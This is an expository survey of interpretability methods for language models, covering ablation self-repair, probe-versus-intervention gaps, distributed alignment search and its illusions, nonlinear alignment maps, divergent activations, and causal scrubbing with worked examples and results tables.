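In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers of a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced each layer's activations with ones resampled from 15 other prompts, and recorded every layer's direct effect before and after. Ablating most layers did less damage than their direct effects predicted, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers, which should only add to the damage.

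In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after they ablated an earlier one. Late MLP layers, which lowered the logit of the most likely token in the intact network, lowered it less once the ablated layer stopped promoting that token. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. This model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which Wang's team had suspected was the cause.

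McGrath and colleagues give two toy models in which ablating a component doesn't change the output. In both, the output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the component's contribution and $f$ is a later component's. In the first model, $f = -x$, so the output is zero whether or not $x$ is there. In the second, $f$ is zero while $x$ is intact and supplies the missing value when $x$ is ablated. Ablation gives the same result in both models, even though the component has no net influence in the first and produces the whole output in the second.

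Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads instead of layers, and ordinary text instead of factual prompts. In Pythia-1B and other models, they resample-ablated one head at a time and looked at the 2 per cent of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

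They traced part of it to the rescaling step that the usual formula for the residual stream leaves out. Before the network reads off its logits, it divides the final vector by a number $S$ proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, which makes the new divisor $S'$ smaller and amplifies everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

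In an invented case, the logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component compensates for its removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for roughly 30 per cent, which they call a rough guide. They describe this figure once as a share of the direct effect and elsewhere as a share of the self-repair. How often the vector shrinks depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91 per cent of the selected tokens under resampling, 99 per cent under mean ablation and 100 per cent under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the divisor or avoiding zero ablation.

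Another part of the compensation came from small sets of neurons that had been counteracting the head's effect and did so less after its removal. For over 40 per cent of the selected tokens in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of a head's direct effect. Different neurons compensated on different prompts, so researchers can't prevent this by disabling a fixed set before repeating the ablation.

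Partial repair is less of a problem when researchers only want to know whether a component matters. With 70 per cent repair, an effect of 1 shrinks to 0.3, which is usually still visible, but a smaller effect can drop below the detection threshold.

### Backups or standing opposition

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had thought unlikely. On their account, the components that seem to compensate for an ablated component were already pushing against it in the intact network, and ablation releases that opposition.

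Researchers asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In every model, setting one or two neurons, which they called the core, to their values on the partner statement removed 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict.

They then set the core to intermediate and extreme values instead of just removing it. If $a$ is the core's normal activation, $m$ the midpoint between its values on the two statements, and $v$ the value the researcher writes in, the *dose* is

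$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the network intact, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 is a full swap. Every ablation corresponds to some dose, though the researcher rarely knows which. Suppose a neuron has activation 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so that $m = 3$. Zero ablation on the true statement gives a dose of $(0-3)/(4-3) = -3$, which inserts a signal for "false" three times as strong as normal instead of just removing the signal for "true".

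For each later neuron or direction $r$, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much it supported the correct verdict at each dose. A backup that switches on in an emergency should stay flat until the core's signal gets weak and then rise. They found something close to a straight line between −1 and 1,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

with a slope reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions they tested. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, which makes them counterweights: the stronger the core's signal, the more they pull against it. One Gemma neuron went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the team withdrew and then reversed the core's signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two held-out doses, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. On the IOI task, seven of the ten GPT-2 heads that the method could reach followed the same rule, and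 all seven were counterweights. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response where the team checked.

A weak ablation effect means different things depending on whether a backup or a counterweight causes it. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3. If a backup adds 0.7 once the head is gone, the head contributed the full 1.0 in the intact network, and ablation understates its role. If a counterweight was subtracting 0.7 in response to the head, the head's net contribution was 0.3. Ablation measures that net contribution correctly and understates only how much the head wrote. A Texas feature with a strong counterweight could therefore look almost unused even though the network represents it strongly.

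The evidence covers a single True/False task and part of the IOI circuit, which is too little to support the claim to have found the one mechanism. The held-out doses also lay between the fitted ones, so another smooth curve might predict them as well as a line does. But the experiment shows that compensation after an ablation is weak evidence of a dormant backup unless researchers have also measured what the supposed backup does in the intact network.

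### Searching for components that interact

If researchers already know the main components, they can ablate those first and see which other ablations then do more damage than before. Gong and colleagues (2026) searched for backups this way. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) wanted a method that doesn't require knowing the main components beforehand.

Researchers patch sets of heads together and hold some later heads at their pre-patch values so that those later heads can't compensate. In the IOI circuit, ordinary corrupting patches gave the backup name movers an effect of 0.74 and the primary ones only 0.14, which reverses their roles. Averaging over different choices of later heads to hold fixed gave 1.16 for the primary name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

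There are too many sets to try, so their program learns which ones are worth testing. It starts with large sets, moves to smaller ones, and ends with a ranking of all the heads. They compared its rankings with those from patching one head at a time, in fifteen combinations of model and task. They measured how much of the behaviour disappears when the top-ranked heads are patched, where 1 equals the effect of patching every head. The program scored 0.65 and single patches scored 0.64. Choosing the best settings for each task raised the program's score to 0.67, but they used the same measure to choose those settings. Holding later heads fixed did not always help, since the program's scores fell on both GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B when it held all the eligible ones fixed. Interactions can reverse a ranking, but on these tasks single patches in one direction found most of what the more elaborate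 search found.

### Features that a probe can read but an edit cannot use

Researchers who have a probe can intervene on its direction alone instead of a whole component, and they often find no effect. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models trained on both text and images use representations shaped by images when they solve spatial puzzles written entirely in words. In one such puzzle, the model reads a series of moves and must decide whether they lead back to the start.

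In each model they computed a direction $v$ that separates the average representation of text from that of images. While the model worked on a puzzle, they removed some or all of each activation's component along this direction:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h^\top v)\,v$$

If the model uses the direction for spatial reasoning, intervening on it should lower performance more on spatial puzzles than on control tasks such as evaluating logical expressions. Two of the models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, gave opposite results. Chameleon-7B represents text and images as tokens in a single vocabulary. BAGEL has separate routes for understanding and generating images, and the table shows results for the understanding route.

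| | Chameleon-7B | BAGEL, understanding route |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: do the moves end ahead of the start or behind it? (67% by always giving the commoner answer) | 84% | 83% |
| Probe that sees only direction $v$: is the puzzle spatial or logical? | 100% | 73% |
| Remove direction $v$ | Spatial puzzle −27.6 points, logic +5.6 | No reliable selective damage |
| Remove 16 directions | Not needed | Spatial −19.7 points, controls −32.3 |

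Both models contain readable information about the route, but removing the single direction selectively damaged spatial reasoning only in Chameleon. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a probe can read a property from a direction that the model doesn't use. They argue that spatial information is present in BAGEL's understanding route but entangled with general ability. That fits the last row, where removing 16 directions did a lot of damage, mostly to the control tasks.

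The failed edits to BAGEL show that nobody found a linear way to control spatial reasoning in that route. "Present but not used" would be too strong a conclusion, because an edit that damages everything can't show whether the model also needed the spatial part. A single direction did work in BAGEL's image-generation route, where removing it lowered scores on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on controls.

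Such a null result can easily mislead. In Chameleon-30B, a larger model from the same study, removing the text–image direction had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. But the team had estimated that direction without passing real images through the model. When they used real images, they got a different direction (cosine similarity of about 0.56), and removing it cut accuracy on the navigation puzzle from 57.6 to 24.0 per cent while logic stayed almost unchanged. Conversely, in Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction with a strong causal effect was worse than an average random direction at separating spatial puzzles from logical ones, so a researcher choosing directions by probe accuracy would have missed it.

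Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through eight stages of training. From the earliest stage, linear probes identified the target property almost perfectly at every size. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect on the model's answer with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, the probe's direction did no better than the random ones. It made the answer worse in four combinations from early in training and helped in one.

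Xun's experiment supports a claim about the probe's direction, which is narrower than Xun's conclusion that properties become readable before they become causal. By the end of training, the 12-billion-parameter model's own answer scores separated the property's two values well (0.909, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so information about the property was reaching the output. Pushing along the probe's direction at that stage still had no detectable effect. The model must have been using the information in a form that the edit didn't change.

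## When an intervention appears to confirm a feature the network does not use

When editing a probe's direction changes nothing, as in most of Xun's tests, a researcher can drop the probe and search directly for a direction that gives the expected output when swapped. The search may find a feature the probe missed. But it selects only for the expected output, and an activation space with thousands of dimensions may contain a direction that gives this output even though the network doesn't normally use it.

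### Learning which subspace to swap

Researchers repeat an interchange intervention, such as swapping Texas for California, over many pairs of prompts and report the share of predictions that come true, called the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA). According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score on every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect on the network as on the causal model. In practice, the score covers only the interventions researchers try.

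To swap the state, a researcher has to know which part of the activation encodes it. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns this from examples. It looks for a *subspace*, a direction or set of directions. The researcher supplies

- a causal model, such as City → State → Capital, and the variable to test;
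- a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions the variable should occupy;
- pairs of prompts, a target (Dallas) and a source (Oakland), with the output that the causal model predicts after the swap.

DAS learns a matrix $W$ that rotates the activation $h$ so that the first few coordinates of $Wh$ hold the state. If $D$ keeps those coordinates and sets the others to zero, the swapped activation, in the notation of Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, is

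$$\hat h = W^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,W h_{target} + D\,W h_{source}\big]$$

Training adjusts $W$, and leaves the network's own weights alone, to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p\big(c_k \mid x_k, \hat h_k\big)$$

where $x_k$ is the target prompt and $c_k$ the predicted new output. The search succeeds if IIA is high on pairs that it didn't train on. A later version, Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions to swap.

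A high score doesn't show that the subspace holds the variable the researcher named. In the original DAS experiments, the search found a perfect match for a variable that recorded whether one word entails another, but that subspace could be broken down further into representations of word identity. Likewise, a subspace thought to hold the state might carry the city. Researchers can check this by swapping the same subspace in a prompt whose answer depends on the city, such as one asking for its mayor. If the subspace holds only the state, the answer should stay the same.

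### A patch that works although neither half does

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a worse failure, in which the swap gives the right output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Patching along a single direction $v$ of length 1 changes the activation to

$$h_{patched} = h_{target} + (v^\top h_{source} - v^\top h_{target})\,v$$

Suppose a layer's activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for cities in Texas and −1 for cities in California, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every ordinary prompt, although a negative value would make later layers favour "Sacramento". The activation is therefore $(1, 0)$ for Dallas and $(-1, 0)$ for Oakland. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction *causally disconnected* and the second *dormant*.

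Patching from Oakland into Dallas along the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, replaces Dallas's component of $1/\sqrt2$ with Oakland's $-1/\sqrt2$. This adds $-\sqrt2\,v = (-1,-1)$ to the Dallas activation.

| Patch from Oakland into Dallas | New activation | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (−1, 0) | None, because nothing reads it |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | None, because both prompts have 0 there |
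| Both coordinates, each copied in full | (−1, 0) | None |
| The diagonal | (0, −1) | Moves towards "Sacramento" |

The intervention uses the difference between the prompts in the first coordinate to push along the second, which produces the effect. If $v$ lies at an angle $\alpha$ to the first axis, the push along the second is proportional to $\cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search for the strongest effect will therefore mix the two directions equally.

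The table also includes a test for this problem. Researchers split the learned direction into the part that can affect later computation and the part that can't, then patch along each separately. If the direction is faithful, patching along the first part alone should produce most of the effect.

### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, in which the model must choose between two names. The model uses the order in which the two names first appeared, and certain attention heads pass this information to the name movers through the residual stream. The MLP in layer 8 (counting from 0) lies between those heads and the name movers, and Wang's team had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on this MLP's neurons and on the residual stream after that layer.

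The split is easy to make in an MLP layer. In GPT-2 small, a matrix compresses the layer's 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers before they enter the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. The residual stream has no such dimensions, so the researchers instead used the directions that three name mover heads do not read. The table shows what share of the logit difference between the two names each patch removed on average. A value above 100 per cent means the other name has the higher logit on average after the patch.

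| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The direction DAS found | 47% | 141% |
| Its readable part | 14% | 128% |
| Its unread part | 0% | 14% |

In the residual stream, the readable part of the direction works nearly as well as the whole direction. In the MLP, removing a part that can't influence the output by itself eliminates most of the effect, and patching all the neurons slightly favours the correct name.

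The direction in the MLP had passed a test on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so it wasn't a product of overfitting. As another control, Makelov and colleagues ran an MLP with random weights on the same input, patched it, and added only the resulting change in its output to the real layer's output. DAS found a direction in the random MLP with an even stronger effect. The direction therefore seems to depend more on where the layer is in the network than on what the layer has learned. They expect such directions in most MLP layers between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it.

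They found the same pattern when they made GPT2-XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that such patches are closely related to ROME, a method for editing a fact by changing a layer's weights. This helps explain an earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that edits can succeed in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

### Whether to call it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that such directions are common but call them facts about distributed representations, not illusions. They argue that the splitting test also rejects good directions, because activations naturally vary along directions that later layers don't use, and a faithful direction can include some of that variation.

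Their example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The third value carries the signal. But when they patch from $x=5$ into $x=1$ using only the readable part of the third value's direction, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20 per cent of the full change.

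That figure depends on leaving the readable part at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line it spans, which means rescaling it to length 1, and the output is then 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but by this arithmetic it removes the objection. This still doesn't vindicate the test in the toy network. With a single output, the readable part of every direction lies on the same line, so the "illusory" direction passes too, and the example is too small to settle the dispute.

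Their other objections concern the experiments. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. They regard this as finding nothing, since DAS scored around 85 per cent in a study of the language model Alpaca. They also point out that a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. But GPT-2 starts this task with odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name, and removing 47 per cent of that logit difference cuts the odds to about 6 to 1. That is a real effect for one component, though too weak to show by itself that the network stores the name order there.

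The criticism of the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction might just make the model return the source prompt's answer. Success would then be weak evidence of how the model recalls facts.

The two groups also differ over what the MLP contains. It might have two subspaces that carry the name order and cancel each other out, so that patching one would end the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, partly because the search also succeeded with random weights. Wu and colleagues are more willing to treat such structure as a discovery about the network. On both accounts, the MLP as a whole has little influence on the choice of name in an ordinary run, and a successful patch along one direction doesn't show otherwise.

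### Maps that can match any algorithm

DAS rotates the activations, so it can find a variable only if it occupies a linear subspace. A researcher who suspects that Texas lies along a curve could replace the rotation with a nonlinear *alignment map*. An alignment map is any reversible function from activations to new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of those coordinates, then applies the inverse function to return to ordinary activations.

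Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations, so no information about the input disappears.
3. At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
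4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign separate groups of them to the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means the map can recover the input from the activation, and the third means it can produce an activation that gives whatever output the algorithm requires. The map can therefore compute the algorithm itself, so a researcher could use it to "confirm" the two-step model in a network that answers by lookup. The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that a researcher could learn it from a limited number of examples.

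Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. In one task, a network had to decide whether two pairs of items were either both equal or both unequal. On a small network trained for this task, linear maps lost accuracy in the third layer, as in the original DAS work, but nonlinear maps were nearly perfect at every layer. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map still reached more than 80 per cent IIA.

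Another experiment used the IOI task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. It tested the hypothesis that the model first determines whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent IIA on models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model started to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps approached 100 per cent only once the model was fully trained.

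In practice, the maps failed to match one algorithm for the equality task, which copied the first item into an intermediate variable. IIA for that algorithm stayed around 50 per cent with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity. In the IOI task, maps trained on one set of names failed on a different set, which suggests that much of the apparent match depended on the training names.

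### Restricting the maps

One response is to allow only linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues recommend when there is reason to believe that the feature is linear. A researcher who does this would miss a curved representation of Texas, and can't use the results to show that features are linear without assuming the conclusion. Linear maps can also produce false matches. The misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP was linear, and Sutter and colleagues' linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map may learn part of the task.

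Researchers could also allow nonlinear maps but penalize their complexity. Those who use probes have debated the same issue, and Sutter and colleagues cite control tasks and description length as possible models, though they note that neither settled the debate. They know of no principled way to decide how much complexity a given accuracy justifies. Comparing with random networks at least gives a reference point. If a map matches the two-step model to a trained network but an equally complex map fails on a random one, the match depends on something the trained network learned.

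Wu and colleagues add that, for any map, researchers should train DAS on many examples and test it on separate ones, because it has learned parameters. A map that works for cities outside its training examples is better evidence for a State variable than one that works only for Dallas and Oakland.

### Activations outside their normal range

The diagonal patch moved the second coordinate to −1, a value it never has on ordinary prompts. Grant and colleagues show that interventions often produce such *divergent* activations, even when every copied value is natural. Suppose that natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre. Swapping coordinates can take activations outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the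 axes.

Grant and colleagues then compared natural activations with those altered by three common methods: adding the difference between two groups' averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. All three moved activations measurably away from the natural distribution. They also note that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by as much as 15 in their interventions.

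Divergence is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it, but it can activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs never use. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit with three ReLU units that answers A when their total is above zero and B otherwise. They then tried to change the answer from B to A by adding the difference between the average activations for A and B.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
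|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first kind, after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second kind, after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits give the expected answer, but in the first, the answer depends entirely on unit 3, which no natural input activates. A researcher who checked only the outputs would count both edits as confirmation. In an extended version of the circuit, the first edit gave A in some contexts and an unrelated third answer in others, so a test in one context could miss the damage.

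To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues average natural activations that have the variable values the swap should produce, then train DAS with a penalty on the swapped activations' distance from that average. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. On artificial data, alignments with less divergence transferred better to classes outside the training set. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general method for telling harmful from harmless divergence.

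In the Dallas test, no natural prompt combines Dallas with California, so a researcher also can't collect natural activations for that combination, and the test has to move activations somewhat outside their normal range. One version of the penalty compares each variable's subspace separately, so it needs only ordinary examples of California, but it can't detect whether the combination itself activates something unusual.

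### Controls for a successful swap

Each of the following controls catches some false confirmations and misses others.

| Control | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Train on some cities and test on others, in new sentences | A map that memorised its examples | The MLP direction in GPT-2, which worked on new names and sentences |
| Repeat the search on a random network | A map flexible enough to do the task itself | A misleading direction that relies on the trained layers around it |
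| Give only the layer under test random weights | A direction that exists because of the layer's position | A problem that appears only with the layer's learned weights |
| Swap random directions of the same length | An effect that any similar change would have | The advantage of choosing the best direction from many |
| Patch the readable and unread parts separately, then the whole component | A disconnected direction combined with a dormant one | A readable part that carries the wrong variable |
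| Compare swapped activations with natural ones | Dormant directions and hidden pathways | A small divergence with a large effect |

Random directions are too easy a comparison for a learned direction, because DAS has already selected the direction with the strongest effect. A fairer control is to run the same search with scrambled predictions, much as Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction to scrambled cue labels. For the last control, researchers can compare the distance between swapped and natural activations with the distance between two natural samples. They should also look for units that are active only after the swap, because an average distance could hide a single unit like the third unit in Grant and colleagues' circuit.

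Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream instead of inside an MLP, because the output of earlier layers can't bypass a patch there. They also checked their residual-stream direction against evidence that DAS hadn't used. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most affects the name movers' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Only the heads that Wang's team had already identified as the source of the signal made contributions along that direction that differed between the two name orders.

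## Testing a whole causal model against its rivals

The two-step model of the Dallas prompt has one variable between input and output, so a researcher can test it with one kind of swap. Most published hypotheses have many more variables, and each variable might pass its own test even if the hypothesis leaves out much of what the network does. To find out how much of a behaviour a hypothesis explains, researchers have to test all its parts together, including its assumptions about which components don't matter.

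### How causal scrubbing works

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method for testing a whole causal model. The method replaces activations only with ones that are equivalent under the hypothesis, so researchers always predict that performance will stay the same, whereas in an interchange intervention they predict a new output. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements the hypothesis permits in a single run.

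1. Write the network as a graph $G$ whose nodes are computations, such as attention heads.
2. Write the hypothesis as a smaller graph $I$, and match each of its nodes to a node of $G$. Any part of $G$ without a match is supposed not to matter.
3. Pick a reference input $x$ from the dataset $D$.
4. Work backwards from the output. For each node $n$ of $I$, pick a random input $x'$ that gives $n$ the same value as the current reference does:

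$$x' \sim \mathrm{Uniform}\{x' \in D : n(x') = n(x)\}$$

5. Use $x'$ as the reference for whatever feeds into that node, and repeat until reaching the input.
6. For parts that shouldn't matter, use activations from any random input.
7. Score the final output against the label of the original $x$, and average over many inputs.

Redwood Research reports the result as the share of the loss recovered:

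$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{base} - L_{scrubbed}}{L_{base} - L_{model}}$$

$L_{model}$ is the loss of the untouched network, and $L_{base}$ is the loss when the replacements destroy everything the researcher wanted to explain.

In an invented example, a network reads four bits and outputs whether the number of ones is odd. A researcher thinks that component A computes whether bits 1 and 2 differ, that B does the same for bits 3 and 4, and that the network outputs "odd" if exactly one of them detects a difference. For the input 1011, A should detect a difference and B should not. Causal scrubbing might replace A's activation with its activation on 0100, where bits 1 and 2 also differ, and B's with its activation on 0111, where bits 3 and 4 are also equal. If the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs "odd".

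The table shows the accuracy after scrubbing for three networks that all solve the task perfectly.

| What the network really does | Hypothesis: the network computes parity somehow | Hypothesis: A compares bits 1 and 2, B compares bits 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A compares bits 1 and 2, B compares 3 and 4 | 100% | 100% |
| A compares bits 1 and 3, B compares 2 and 4 | 100% | 50% |
| A looks up the whole answer, B does nothing | 100% | 50% |

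The detailed hypothesis drops to chance on the two networks that work differently, but the vague one passes on all three because it permits only swaps between inputs with the same parity.

The result also depends on the test data. If bits 2 and 3 were equal in every test input, the detailed hypothesis would pass on the second network too. A researcher could still catch the error by adding to the hypothesis that A ignores bits 3 and 4, because the algorithm would then give A those bits from unrelated inputs.

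### The parenthesis checker

Redwood Research tried the method on a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer, trained to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and no parenthesis closes before it opens. Based on earlier work, the team believed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 compared the number of opening and closing parentheses, and that head 2.1 checked whether any parenthesis closed before it opened. (The first number in a head's name is its layer, counting from 0.)

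This first hypothesis recovered 88 per cent of the loss, but the score alone didn't show what the hypothesis was missing. The team found the missing part by looking at strings like ")(()", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but start with a closing one. Head 2.0 treated these strings as unbalanced, so it was checking more than the totals. The team revised the hypothesis to say that heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check the first character, and the score rose to 93 per cent.

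They then tried to explain how the heads got their information. An earlier head, 0.0, seemed to measure the proportion of opening parentheses from each position to the end of the string. The team tested the nesting check one position at a time on this assumption, and the hypothesis recovered 77 per cent. Head 0.0 also attended somewhat to earlier positions, and a corrected formula for the proportion raised the score to 84 per cent.

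| Hypothesis | Loss | Recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Heads check totals and nesting | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, plus the first character | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Also how the network computes the totals | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Instead, how it computes the nesting | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both computations | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Outputs shuffled between strings | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

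Scores fell as the hypothesis became more specific, partly because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements. The most detailed version combined activations from up to 51 strings in one run, so a small error in the hypothesis had many chances to lower the score.

A program that ignored the string would have scored higher than 72 per cent, so that figure isn't the share of the network that the team understood. About 26 per cent of the strings were balanced. Giving every string a 26 per cent chance of being balanced produces a loss of 0.57, which would count as recovering 87 per cent. Shuffling sets such a low standard because this network is almost certain of every answer, so its wrong answers after shuffling add a lot to the loss. Accuracy is more favourable to the hypothesis, at 82 per cent compared with 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced".

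### Induction heads

The second application produced a clearer refutation. An *induction head* is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D", "urs" appears again later, the head attends to the earlier "ley" and raises the model's probability that "ley" comes next.

An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position, and copies a *value* from the positions that match. The usual account is that the query carries the current token ("urs"), the value carries the token to be copied ("ley"), and the key at "ley" carries the preceding token ("urs"), which a head in the previous layer copied there. This account implies that the query and value need nothing from the previous attention layer, and that the key needs only one head from it.

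*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests these implications on a two-layer model without MLPs. The team selected text where induction was likely to help, and set 0% at the loss when the induction heads ran on unrelated text. Running the heads on unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, so the percentages below are shares of that 0.053 increase. They aren't comparable with the percentages for the parenthesis checker, where 0% was the loss after shuffling the outputs.

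| Hypothesis about the induction heads' inputs | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All heads in the previous layer contribute, with fixed attention patterns | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four of the earlier heads run without restrictions | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
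| Three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The usual account was most clearly wrong about the query, which did depend on the previous attention layer. Heads in that layer often attend to the current token and add a transformed copy of it, and the induction heads had apparently learned to use these copies. In the second row, the team allowed this contribution but took the attention patterns from unrelated text, so the induction heads couldn't use how attention varied with context.

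They then guessed that the heads matched sequences of tokens instead of single ones. A repeat of "D" followed by "urs" is better evidence that "ley" comes next than a repeat of "urs" alone. Allowing sequences of three tokens raised the total to 76 per cent.

The remaining problem came from three heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. On one text, such a head attended to all the copies of "Democratic". Its average pattern over many texts misrepresented this, because it put most of the attention on the current token and spread most of the rest thinly. Letting these heads and the previous-token head run normally recovered 91 per cent, but explained less of what they do. In the first layer, every copy of a token has the same content, so attending to another copy has the same effect as attending to the current token. The team preferred a final version that replaced the three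 heads' varied patterns with this simple rule and still recovered 86 per cent.

A higher score is not always better, because a hypothesis under which everything matters permits no replacements and so recovers 100 per cent. Researchers therefore have to weigh the score against how much the hypothesis rules out, and Redwood Research has no agreed way to do this. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, wrote some months later that "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and eventually concluded that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy examples. Another researcher in the same discussion pointed out that the method had worked reasonably well on small models, and that an account of how one network did modular arithmetic had held up when tested with it.

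### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) ran the method on small artificial graphs whose workings they knew, to find out when it gives the wrong verdict. One graph added four digits in order, as $((x_0 + x_1) + x_2) + x_3$. They tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. The hypothesis that swapped only the first two digits correctly had no loss, because that swap changes no intermediate sum. The more intermediate sums a hypothesis got wrong, the higher its loss.

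But causal scrubbing can't distinguish two procedures that always give the same result unless the hypothesis specifies their steps. Scheurer and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a graph compared $x_0$ with $x_1$ directly, when it actually compared $1/x_0$ with $1/x_1$. The hypothesis passed with zero loss, although it left out a step in the graph.

They also found wrong hypotheses that passed despite predicting different outputs. This happens when scrubbing improves the network's answers on some inputs and worsens them on others by the same amount, so the average stays the same. It occurs mainly when the original network makes mistakes.

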